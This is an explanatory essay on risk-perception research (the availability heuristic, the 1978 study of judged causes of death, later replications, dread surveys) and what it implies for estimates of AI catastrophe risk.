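# Do forecasters overweight vivid catastrophes relative to mundane hazards?

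## What it means to overweight a catastrophe

Psychologists who study risk perception ask how likely people think a danger is, how much they fear it and what they will give up to avoid it. The field's best-known claim is that people exaggerate dramatic dangers, such as murder and tornadoes, and neglect less dramatic ones, such as asthma and diabetes. People now apply this claim to artificial intelligence. A number of AI researchers think that advanced AI systems could kill most or all of humanity, and some of them estimate the probability. Critics argue that these estimates are too high because a machine uprising is easy to picture and familiar from films. Other writers use the same psychology to argue that estimates of extinction will be too low because nobody has lived through one.

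In a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, a group of researchers introduced extinction by superintelligent AI as "a well-known Hollywood plotline" and described a "frenzy of concern" after the release of ChatGPT. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) build a theory around the suspicion that Hollywood feeds this concern. They apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to dangers. In their view, Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, has a charisma that climate change lacks. Because people can worry about only so much, they argue, worry about Skynet displaces worry about climate change. They suggest identifying suspect worry by asking whether it rose because of new evidence or because a film did well. But they explicitly decline to estimate how probable a hostile superintelligence is, so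 they give no standard for judging how much worry is too much.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) makes the opposite case in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, using an analogy with floods. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible, and when dams stop the small floods, residents take fewer precautions and average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate extinction risks for the same reason, since humanity has never experienced an extinction event, but he doesn't measure anyone's estimate of extinction. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, calls a similar blind spot the "unavailability heuristic" in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk public lecture.

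Both camps rely on the *availability heuristic*, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described in *Judgment under uncertainty*. People judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but other things affect recall too. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that watching a house burn probably raises a person's estimate of how likely house fires are more than reading about a fire in the local paper. *Salience* is how readily a danger comes to mind, whatever the reason. *Vividness* is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a danger or its description is. Vividness is one source of salience. Repetition is another, so diabetes is highly salient to a nurse who treats it every day, even though it isn't vivid.

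Salience could push estimates of AI catastrophe in either direction, according to Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), two cognitive scientists who reviewed the biases that might distort judgments about AI. Killer-robot films and frequent alarming headlines could raise the estimates, while reassuring advertisements and the lack of any precedent could lower them. The heuristic itself doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

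### Probability, feeling and weight

People disagree about whether catastrophes are overweighted partly because they use the word in different ways. They may mean that people overestimate a catastrophe's probability, that the danger feels worse than its probability warrants, or that people give it too large a *decision weight*, which is how much an outcome counts in a choice.

Suppose 1,000 people live below a dam. Each year the dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, which would kill all of them. The road past the town kills one person every year. The dam and the road therefore each cause one expected death a year. Over a very long time, if people resettled the town after every failure, each hazard would kill about 1,000 people per thousand years, but the dam's deaths would come 1,000 at a time.

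The mayor thinks the dam has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The mayor isn't frightened and budgets strictly by expected deaths, so the dam gets ten times as much safety money as the road. The split is uneven only because the mayor's estimate is wrong. The teacher knows the true chance and lies awake whenever it rains, but still votes to split the money evenly because the expected deaths are equal. The doctor also knows the true chance and sleeps soundly, but wants three quarters of the money for the dam because a dam failure would destroy the town and a year of road deaths would not.

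Better statistics would correct the mayor's judgment but not the teacher's or the doctor's, and it isn't clear that the doctor's needs correcting. People who think 1,000 deaths are equally bad whether they happen together or separately will think the doctor gives the dam too much weight, while people who think a town has value beyond that of its individual residents will disagree. Records of dam failures can't settle that disagreement.

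The economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define the doctor's attitude precisely in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. They compare risks that have the same expected number of deaths but differ in how widely the possible death tolls spread. Let *D* and *D′* be the uncertain death tolls of two risks. *D* is the more catastrophic if E[*f*(*D*)] ≤ E[*f*(*D′*)] for every concave function *f* (one whose graph never bends upward). This condition implies that the expected deaths are equal, and it ranks the dam as more catastrophic than the road. A *catastrophe-averse* person prefers the less catastrophic risk. Because the expected deaths are equal, that preference can't come from overestimating a probability.

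Catastrophe aversion is not always sensible. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the US president and vice president fly on separate planes so that one crash can't kill both. But they also recall an argument by the economist Thomas Schelling about a family of four who must fly when one of four planes has a hidden defect. Each person's chance of dying is the same whether they fly together or separately, but if they fly together, a crash will leave almost nobody to grieve.

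The economist Richard Zeckhauser, in *Economics of catastrophes*, thinks people give extra weight to deaths that come together, and regards this as a kind of overcounting. When an airliner crashed on its way into Pittsburgh in 1994, the public treated the crash as a catastrophe, but not the thousand or so road deaths of the same week. The survey evidence that Rheinberger and Treich collected points mostly the other way. Of the 19 results they list from studies of choices about other people's lives, 13 show a preference for the *more* catastrophic option, 3 show catastrophe aversion and 3 are mixed. In a typical question, respondents choose between a certain loss of some lives and a gamble that might kill nobody or everybody, and they tend to take the gamble. These are hypothetical choices, mostly about fewer than 1,000 people, so they provide little evidence about extinction. Still, they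 are a reason not to infer decision weights from public alarm.

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, accept that people fear concentrated deaths more but argue that this isn't necessarily a bias. Their simplest model has 40 people in four age groups of ten, where each young adult has one child per time step. If five young adults die at once, the population falls to 35, then to 30 because five fewer children are born. If the same five die one per step, the population reaches 30 four steps later. Over the whole period, the population loses 20 more person-steps of life when the deaths are sudden. Larger simulations, including one with the US population of 2010, gave broadly the same result. But much of the gap seems to come from timing, because both dangers start at the same moment and the spread-out deaths therefore happen later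 on average. The gap would shrink if the slow danger had begun earlier.

The distinction between weight and probability matters for AI. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that well-qualified commentators on AI risk have overlooked this. On that principle, a person can put AI catastrophe at 1%, or well below, and still want governments to treat it as urgent, so wanting urgent action is not evidence that the person's estimate is too high. Likewise, Agar and Vilaça's complaint about misplaced worry could be right even if every published probability were accurate.

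### Two errors in a judged frequency

If the complaint is about probability, it could still refer to two different errors. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) separated them in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, a study of how often people think Americans die of various causes. *Primary bias* is the tendency to overestimate how often rare things happen and underestimate how often common things happen, whatever they are. *Secondary bias* is the over- or underestimation of a particular hazard compared with others that are equally frequent.

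Imagine a survey that asks people to estimate the annual deaths from dozens of hazards, from very rare to very common. Based on a curve fitted to all the answers, the typical estimate for a hazard that kills 100 people a year is 300. Four of the hazards kill 100 people a year. These numbers are invented.

| Hazard | Actual deaths a year | Judged deaths a year | Usual judgment at this frequency | Judged ÷ usual |
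|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder falls | 100 | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Frostbite | 100 | 330 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Infected cuts | 100 | 150 | 300 | 0.5 |
| Tunnel fires | 100 | 1,500 | 300 | 5.0 |

People overestimate all four. The threefold jump from 100 to 300 is primary bias, which would affect any hazard of this size, however mundane. The last column shows secondary bias, which Lichtenstein and colleagues measured as the distance between the judgment for a hazard and the fitted curve. People overestimate tunnel fires by a factor of fifteen, with a factor of three from their rarity and a factor of five specific to tunnel fires. Infected cuts have a negative secondary bias even though people overestimate them too. The curve runs below the true figures for very common causes of death, so people can give a dramatic but common cause a higher estimate than others of similar frequency and still underestimate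 it.

Salience could explain only the last column. Primary bias may not need a psychological explanation specific to danger. Bodemer and colleagues note that part of it could be regression to the mean, the tendency of noisy guesses about extreme values to land closer to the middle.

People who say films inflate estimates of AI catastrophe are alleging a secondary bias. If the estimates were too high merely because people round up all tiny probabilities, they would overestimate an equally improbable but boring catastrophe by the same amount, and the ranking of the two wouldn't change. Calculating secondary bias the way the table does requires the true frequency of AI catastrophe and a set of equally frequent hazards to compare it with, and neither exists.

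### Who forecasts, and what anyone can check

Researchers judge probability forecasts first by their *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 should happen. Calibration is hard to check when probabilities are small. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 unrelated events, one should happen on average, but there is a better than one in three chance that none will.

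A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Tversky and Kahneman's example is Steve, a shy and tidy man who loves detail. People guess that he is a librarian because he resembles one, and forget that there are many more farmers than librarians. The base rate comes from a *reference class*, the set of past cases the forecaster considers relevant. This class is easy to choose for Steve but not for AI, because new technologies, wars, and extinctions of other species are all plausible choices and give very different rates. A forecaster who uses past human extinctions gets a rate of zero, which Yudkowsky warns against trusting in his flood-plain argument.

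Studies also differ in whose judgments they test. Much of the older research tested members of the public, often students. *Domain experts* are specialists in the risk in question, such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. *Superforecasters* are generalists whom researchers selected for outstanding scores in earlier forecasting tournaments, where participants put probabilities on future events and organizers score them afterwards. Crowd forecasts and prediction markets pool many people's judgments. A crowd forecast is an average or median of individual forecasts, while a prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. A bias in one of these groups needn't appear in another. In his Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lecture, Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes that nobody has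 experienced, which reverses the usual picture of a nervous public and calm experts. That could be because experts foresee these risks better, or because working on them all day makes them more salient.

Researchers can measure both primary and secondary bias in the public's judgments about causes of death by comparing them with official statistics, which are good estimates. Tournament forecasts can't be checked until their questions resolve. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the resulting trade-off: short-run questions resolve quickly but may have little to do with extinction, while the long-run questions that matter most can take decades. They also want forecasters to practice specifically with probabilities below 1%.

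Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't yet be scored against an outcome, and if a catastrophe happened, there might be no survivors to score them. Researchers can still compare groups, check whether a person's answers contradict each other, or measure how much a change of wording shifts them. Karger and colleagues propose another substitute, reciprocal scoring, in which teams of accurate forecasters predict the median forecast of another such team and get feedback within days. They treat it as a silver standard and want to validate it against real outcomes where those are available. On questions without outcomes, two teams that share a bias, whether from the same films or the same uneventful history, could predict each other almost perfectly even if both were wrong.

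## The 1978 study of judged causes of death and its replications

The belief that people exaggerate dramatic deaths comes largely from one study. In the mid-1970s, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often Americans die of 41 causes, from vitamin poisoning to heart disease, and compared the answers with official death statistics. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes and underestimate undramatic ones, and suggested that lopsided news coverage was partly responsible. Textbooks and popular books have repeated this conclusion, often to illustrate the availability heuristic. But Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, noted that the original paper did not statistically test the difference between dramatic and undramatic causes, and found little sign of that difference in later data.

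### Pairs, estimates and a fitted curve

In the first experiment, 111 University of Oregon students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters judged 106 pairs of causes. For each pair, they marked the cause more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year and wrote how many times more likely it was. The league members, whom the researchers regarded as some of the best-informed people in town, chose correctly in 77% of pairs, compared with 71% for the students.

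Most people chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but their estimates of the ratio were much less accurate. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but four out of five students thought accidents killed more, and their average estimate was 25 accident deaths for every stroke death. About two thirds of the students and two thirds of the league members thought homicide killed more people than suicide, though it killed 23% fewer. Other answers identified the more common cause but greatly exaggerated the difference. Car accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the students' average estimate was 356 times. Students and league members made similar errors on the same pairs.

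A ratio doesn't reveal which of its two causes someone has misjudged. So 74 people who answered an advertisement in the campus newspaper estimated the yearly deaths from each cause directly. To give them a sense of scale, Lichtenstein and colleagues told 40 of them that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the truth. The researchers dropped four people with implausible answers, took the geometric mean of the rest (an average that a single wild guess can't dominate) and fitted a curve. For the group that heard about car accidents, the curve was

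log *J* = 0.07 (log *T*)² + 0.03 log *T* + 2.27

where *T* is the true number of deaths a year, *J* is the typical estimate and the logarithms are to base 10. If *T* is 100, *J* comes out at about 400. If *T* is 100,000, *J* is about 15,000. This is the primary bias, with the switch from overestimation to underestimation at about 800 deaths a year.

The table gives eight of the causes, with the secondary bias in the last two columns.

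| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate (group told of 50,000 car deaths) | Estimate (group told of 1,000 electrocutions) | Estimate ÷ curve, car group | Estimate ÷ curve, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 627 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
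| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Car accidents | 55,350 | supplied | 33,884 | supplied | 5.8 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Both groups in the study underestimated the number of murders. One group's estimate was less than half the true number, and the other's was a fifth of it. Many people who cite the study say it found that people overestimate murder, but this is true only relative to most other common causes of death, which people underestimated by more. People overestimated deaths from tornadoes and floods both compared with the true numbers and relative to other causes.

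### Newspapers and warnings

To find the source of the secondary biases, Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in the Eugene *Register-Guard* in alternate months of 1975 (184 days) and measured how many square inches they were given. The paper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, and gave homicide about fourteen times as much space as suicide. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Tornadoes, which kill few people, were the eighth most frequently reported cause. In a companion article, Combs and Slovic (1979) likewise found that the press greatly underreported disease and overreported violent and catastrophic deaths.

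The number of deaths the newspaper reported from a cause was the best single predictor of that cause's secondary bias, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups. The researchers also asked 13 colleagues how many people each cause typically kills in one fatal episode. Seven causes scored 1.5 or more, and six of them were among the ten that people overestimated most relative to the curve. This part of the study bears most directly on catastrophes, but the list included few causes that kill many people at once, and most of the seven were hazards such as fires and car crashes that usually kill one or two.

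These correlations are compatible with newspapers distorting people's estimates, but they cover only 40 causes and one local newspaper, and the authors had another explanation. Most of their participants were young. Students would have known few people who had died of stroke or diabetes and rather more who had died in car crashes, so they could have reached the same skewed estimates even if newspapers had not influenced them.

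The study's last two experiments tested whether a warning would improve judgments. In one, 30 students read that people overestimate causes that are easy to imagine, memorable or heavily publicized, and that they should try not to let these things influence them. They then judged 31 of the original pairs, most of which earlier participants had badly misjudged. A control group of 22 students judged the same pairs without a warning. The warned group chose most accurately on 10 pairs, the control group on 12 and the students from the first experiment on 9. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students in the first experiment estimated a ratio of 106 on average, and the warned students estimated 135.

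In the other experiment, the researchers showed people the earlier, wrong answers to 19 pairs and asked them to do better. Some participants also got an explanation, with worked examples, of how publicity and memorability lead people astray. On average, 53.8% of those who got the explanation improved on the old answer, against 52.4% of those who didn't. It isn't very surprising that the explanation failed, since someone who learns that the press exaggerates homicide still doesn't know by how much, or whether their own estimate already allows for it.

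### Primary bias without any error about drama

Primary bias can arise even in someone who handles poor information sensibly and has no view about which dangers are dramatic, though it looks like a fault in how people think about danger.

Suppose the yearly deaths from a set of hazards center on 1,000 and range from a handful to hundreds of thousands. A person vaguely remembers how common each hazard is. The memory is often wrong by a factor of ten, but it is as likely to be too low as too high, so a hazard that kills 10 people might come to mind as 1 or as 100. If people simply reported these memories, the typical estimate for each hazard would be correct. So noisy memory alone doesn't create a primary bias, at least if researchers average the answers on a logarithmic scale.

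But reporting the remembered number is a poor policy. A hazard remembered as killing 10 people might really kill 10, or it might be a more common hazard that the person has misremembered. Most hazards in the set kill more than 10 people, so the memory is more likely to be too low than too high, and the best estimate lies somewhere between 10 and 1,000. How far to move depends on how noisy the memory is compared with how much the hazards really differ. Suppose that, measured in powers of ten, the true frequencies have a variance of 3 and the memory errors a variance of 1. The best estimate then keeps 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or three quarters, of the remembered distance from the average. A hazard that kills 10 people is two powers of ten below 1,000, so the typical estimate for it is 1.5 powers of ten below 1,000, or about 32. By the same arithmetic, the typical estimate for a hazard that kills 100,000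 is about 32,000.

| True deaths a year | Typical raw memory | Estimate after shrinking toward 1,000 | Estimate after shrinking toward 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 56,000 |

This person overestimates the rare hazard threefold and underestimates the common one threefold, but across the whole set the shrunken estimates are closer to the truth than the raw memories would be.

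The last column adds an anchor, a large number the experimenter mentions at the start that leads the person to take 10,000 rather than 1,000 as the typical toll. Every estimate rises by the same factor, about 1.8, and the switch from over- to underestimation moves from 1,000 deaths to 10,000. Similarly, in Oregon, people told about 50,000 car deaths gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than people told about 1,000 electrocutions, and the switch came at about 800 deaths in the first group and around 250 in the second. So the size of the primary bias, and the causes it applies to, depended partly on which death toll the instructions mentioned.

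Lichtenstein and colleagues also considered anchoring. They asked whether people avoid writing very large numbers, but rejected the idea because other students, who compared how often words appear in English, didn't underestimate the large ratios. They were left suggesting that people recall about the same number of instances of every cause, common or rare, which would flatten the estimates. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) showed that this was wrong for deaths among people's own acquaintances. The number of such deaths Germans could recall rose with the true frequency of the cause, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

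Hertwig and colleagues preferred an explanation based on regression to the mean, following an argument by Gigerenzer and Fiedler. If true and estimated frequencies have the same spread and a correlation *ρ* below 1, causes whose true frequency lies a distance *x* from the average will have estimates that lie, on average, only *ρx* away. The relation is symmetrical, so causes whose *estimate* lies a distance *y* from the average will have true frequencies that lie, on average, only *ρy* away. Whether people seem to overestimate or underestimate rare causes therefore depends on whether a researcher sorts the causes by true frequency or by estimate.

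Hertwig and colleagues checked this with 45 Germans who had estimated deaths from the 1978 list of causes. The curve that predicts estimates from true numbers gives an estimate of about 45 for a cause that kills 10 Germans a year and about 18,000 for one that kills 100,000, which is the usual primary bias. The curve that predicts true numbers from estimates gives about 60 deaths for causes that people put at 10 and about 56,000 for causes they put at 100,000, so the same answers now seem to underestimate rare causes and overestimate common ones. The two curves weren't perfect mirror images, so random error didn't account for everything. Hertwig and colleagues thought the rest might come from a reluctance to write down very large numbers or from the kind of cautious shrinkage in the example above.

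Random error explains secondary bias much less well. Errors that differ from person to person mostly cancel in an average, but the two Oregon groups deviated from their curves in nearly the same places, with a correlation of 0.91. So people shared some source of error, though it was still unclear whether drama contributed to it.

### Friends or headlines

The 1978 paper explained secondary bias by availability without saying exactly what people were supposed to be recalling, or how it turned into a number. Hertwig and colleagues wrote down four possible mechanisms and worked out what each predicted when somebody has to choose the more frequent of two dangers:

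- People count the cases they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances.
- People go by how easily the name of a danger comes to mind. As a stand-in for ease, the researchers counted how often each cause or disease appeared in a German press archive of more than a billion words, and in a later study they timed how quickly people recognized the name.
- People have kept a roughly accurate tally of every danger over the years, and their answers regress somewhat toward the average.
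- People only know how common a broad category is, such as accidents, diseases or natural hazards, and give everything in it the same value.

They compared these predictions with the choices of students in Berlin, using the 1978 list, a list of cancers and a list of infectious diseases. On the 1978 list the students chose correctly in 71% of pairs, almost exactly the same share as the Americans. Over 736 comparisons, the counting of acquaintances and the regressed tally predicted choices about equally well, with a typical gap of 20 percentage points between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a danger. The typical gap was 27 points for ease and 29 for broad categories. Press mentions predicted choices well for cancers but badly for the other two lists.

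The data can't separate counting acquaintances from keeping a tally, although the two processes are quite different and fail in different places. In 199 of the 736 comparisons, most participants picked the wrong danger. Keeping a tally can never predict such errors, because regression shrinks differences but doesn't reverse them. Counting acquaintances predicted 162 of them, but also 74 errors that the majority didn't make. It often makes no prediction at all, and did so in only 24% of cases when the researchers looked at individuals judging cancers and infections, since many people couldn't recall anyone with either disease. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people probably switch between methods according to what they can remember. Paying half of the participants for accuracy didn't change these results.

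The German estimates still contained large errors about particular causes. The median estimate for car accidents was 13,500 deaths a year, against a true figure of about 8,000, while for diabetes it was 400 against nearly 22,000. Both errors fit the idea that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones. Drowning is an exception, since it is dramatic but the median estimate was only 51 deaths a year, against a true figure of 538.

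### Pachur's reanalysis

Pachur set out to determine statistically whether cases like car accidents or cases like drowning are more typical. He searched 816 articles that cite the 1978 paper and sent a request to a mailing list of decision researchers, but found only two replications that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for at least half of the original causes. One was the German study. In the other, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) asked 85 people in Switzerland to estimate deaths from the same causes and to count the cases they could recall from their own circle and, separately, from news and entertainment media.

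Pachur sorted the causes into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones, using remarks in the two American articles from the 1970s, and left out suicide and pregnancy because neither article described them. This sorting is somewhat circular, because Lichtenstein's group had called certain causes sensational when noting that people overestimated them. That should make it easier to find an effect in their data. As a check, 250 Americans recruited online rated how dramatic each cause seemed from 1 to 9, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the sorting.

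Pachur then ranked the causes by actual deaths, estimated deaths and media coverage. A cause's rank is the share of other causes below it. A cause that kills more people than 10 of the 40 others has an actual rank of 0.25. If its estimate is higher than those of 18 others, its judgment rank is 0.45, and the distortion is +0.20. Pachur calculated the distortion in media coverage in the same way, then tested whether dramatic causes had larger distortions than undramatic ones of the same actual rank.

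The results are Bayes factors, which compare how well two models fit the data. A Bayes factor of 8 means that the data are eight times as likely if drama matters as if it doesn't. A Bayes factor below 1 favors the model in which drama doesn't matter.

| Data | Country | Participants | Bayes factor: media overrepresent dramatic causes | Bayes factor: people overestimate dramatic causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
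| Lichtenstein and colleagues | United States | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Hertwig and colleagues | Germany | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann | Switzerland | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three | | 204 | 2,430 | 0.137 |

The media result is very strong overall. Dramatic causes ranked about ten places higher in media coverage, in a list of 41, than undramatic causes of the same frequency (a difference of about 0.26). The German evidence is weak in this table, but the figure rises to 62 when the online drama ratings replace the two-way sorting.

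The press exaggerates dramatic deaths, but people's estimates showed the same bias only in the 1978 study, not in the other two. In the three studies combined, the gap between dramatic and undramatic causes was 0.03, or a little over one place in the list. The Bayes factor of 0.137 means that the data are about seven times as likely if there is no gap as if there is one.

Deaths among people's acquaintances were the best predictor of their estimates. After allowing for the true frequencies, the ranking of causes by these deaths predicted the ranking of estimates in all three studies, with a combined Bayes factor of 120, compared with 0.17 for media coverage. Pachur suggests that people notice where their memories come from and discount those that come from the news. This would be reasonable, since deaths among acquaintances also tracked the true frequencies somewhat better than media coverage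 did. However, the evidence is correlational, and people who already believe that a disease is common may search their memory harder for cases of it.

This result isn't conclusive. Pachur's measure uses ranks, so it misses errors that don't change the order. If everyone tripled their estimate for homicide without homicide overtaking the next cause, the measure would not change. The article argues that the measure can't be too insensitive, because it did detect the distortion in the media and in the 1978 estimates. The analysis also uses each study's average answers, because the individual answers from 1978 are no longer available, and a pattern in averages may not hold for any one person. The teams behind the German and Swiss data did look at individuals and reached similar conclusions.

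Three studies is also a very small sample. An appendix to the article adds eight more sets of estimates, for a total of eleven, but the new sets have no media measures. Pachur says the conclusion still holds, but it is noticeably weaker. The gap between dramatic and undramatic causes grows to 0.05, about two places in the list, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.11. The online drama ratings have a small effect that is probably greater than zero. The Bayes factors, 0.40 and 0.67, are too close to 1 to be strong evidence either way. Together, the eleven sets suggest that drama affects how people rank causes of death slightly or not at all, and far less than it affects news coverage.

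None of these studies measured fear. Pachur separates estimates of frequency from judgments of how risky something feels, which researchers study with surveys of dread and which may follow different rules. Participants could also think about how people they knew had died instead of relying on the media, which nobody can do for a nuclear war or an AI takeover. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases might be even stronger for hazards without statistics, such as genetic engineering and nuclear waste, but they couldn't test this because their method compares estimates with true figures.

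### Are high estimates for floods reasonable?

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, disputes that people who give high estimates for floods, tornadoes or botulism are making a mistake. He argues that these hazards are thick-tailed, meaning that rare extreme events account for a large part of the total harm, and that psychologists therefore compare people's answers with the wrong benchmark.

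Take floods that kill at least *K* people, and let *p* be the probability of one in a given year. Multiplying *K* by *p* gives the expected deaths if every such flood killed exactly *K* people, but some kill many more. For a quantity that follows a bell curve this hardly matters. At a threshold that the quantity exceeds one time in a thousand, the true expected harm is only 1.08 times *K* × *p*, and the ratio gets closer to 1 as the threshold rises. For a thick-tailed quantity that follows a power law, the ratio settles at

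*α* ÷ (*α* − 1)

where *α* describes how quickly extreme events become rarer, and it stays there however high the threshold goes. With *α* at 1.16, which corresponds to the familiar pattern of 20% of people owning 80% of the wealth, the ratio is a little over 7. Someone who is thinking about expected harm when a researcher asks for a probability could therefore give an answer seven times too high and still have a perfectly accurate view of the danger. In Taleb's words, "people do not necessarily separate probabilities from payoffs."

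Participants in the 1978 study estimated deaths per year, not the probability of a flood. Someone who allowed for the size of floods was answering the question correctly, and the official figures allow for size too. The criticism that participants confused probability with harm therefore doesn't quite work for this study.

A better, related objection is that the official figures covered only 1968 to 1973, and a short record of a thick-tailed hazard usually understates its long-run average. Suppose floods kill 100 people in 49 years out of 50 and 10,000 in the remaining year. The long-run average is 298 deaths a year, but a six-year record has an 89% chance of missing the great flood and showing an average of 100. An estimate of 300 would then look three times too high, even though it was close to the long-run average. The German data may contain an example. Official statistics showed no flood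 deaths for 1996 to 2000, while the median estimate was 30 a year. That estimate would be accurate if a flood killed 1,500 Germans every fifty years or so, and five years without flood deaths can't rule that out.

Thick tails might explain part of the pattern. People in Oregon put tornadoes far above lightning, although the two killed about the same number of Americans, and tornadoes can kill dozens of people in a day while lightning usually kills one at a time. The estimates for tornadoes and floods were between three and eight times the official figures, which is about the size of error a thick tail could produce. But the car-accident group estimated 331 fireworks deaths a year when the true number was 6, and nobody expects a fireworks disaster large enough to justify that. They estimated 379 deaths from botulism when the true number was 2, an error far larger than a factor of seven. Car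 accidents stood further above the curve than any other individual cause, though their death toll is about as steady as any on the list.

The objection is probably more important for the hazards the study left out. Lichtenstein and colleagues excluded causes of death that fluctuate a lot from year to year, so their list includes nothing like a pandemic or a war. A short record is a poor guide to the risk of such events, and an estimate well above the recorded rate may be sensible. Taleb's original point about probability and harm also applies more directly to these hazards, because forecasting questions about extinction do ask for a probability. A forecaster who raises that probability because the disaster would be so large has answered the question wrongly, even if their view of the expected harm is right.

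## Surveys of dread and behaviour after disasters

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, three of the psychologists who conducted the 1978 study of judged deaths, studied fear in a parallel series of surveys. They asked people to rate how risky a hazard was rather than estimate how many people it killed. Laypeople's ratings followed the death counts only loosely, and the mismatch was most striking for nuclear power.

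### Thirty hazards and nine scales

*Rating the Risks* (1979) reports a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, including handguns, surgery, vaccinations, power mowers and nuclear power. Participants first considered the ways each one might kill somebody. After ranking the items, they gave the least risky a 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. The laypeople were college students and members of the League of Women Voters and the Active Club, a business and service club. Professional risk assessors did the same task.

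The professionals' ratings correlated 0.92 with the best available figures for yearly deaths. The correlation was 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. The professionals apparently took "risky" to mean "kills many people a year," while laypeople also considered something else.

All four groups also rated the hazards on nine more scales, including whether people face the hazard voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it. Many of the scales overlapped. Hazards that people face voluntarily also tended to be rated as controllable and well understood, so one number could replace all three ratings with little loss. Factor analysis applies this idea to every scale at once, looking for a few weighted combinations of the scales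 that approximately reproduce all the original scores.

Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, were enough to summarise the survey ratings. Slovic's review article *Perception of risk* (1987), which made the method famous, plots 81 hazards on these two factors. Dread combines fear, lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential to kill many people at once, and a hazard that scores high on it is called a *dread risk*. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. Some studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

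Dread predicted laypeople's views of hazards far better than unfamiliarity did. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) reported in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople rated it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity had little to do with their risk ratings. In the 1979 survey, the League members' and students' ratings could be predicted almost perfectly (a multiple correlation of 0.95) from how much people dreaded the hazard, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and their own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The professionals' ratings were not related to any of the nine scales.

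### Why nuclear power came first

The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the Active Club put it eighth and the professionals twentieth. Yet when asked how many Americans nuclear power kills in an average year, the League members typically said about 20 and the students 27. These were their lowest estimates for any item on the list, and both were below the technical estimate of 100.

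The researchers then asked how many times more people each hazard would kill if next year were a disastrous one. For cars, the League members' typical answer was less than 2. For nuclear power it was about 100. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had concluded that the worst credible accident would promptly kill 3,300 people, and put the odds against such an accident in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1.

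To rank nuclear power first by average yearly deaths, a person would have to expect it to kill more people than cars, which killed about 50,000 Americans a year. An accident that killed 100,000 people would have to happen every other year just to match that. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes opponents of nuclear power who thought a serious accident was likely within their lifetime, but who did not expect accidents nearly that often. One accident with 100,000 deaths every 50 years would average 2,000 deaths a year, a twenty-fifth of the road toll. To match cars at that rate, each accident would have to kill 2.5 million people. Some opponents did talk about millions of deaths, so their ranking may have fitted their beliefs. Most of the others must have been responding to something besides the average toll.

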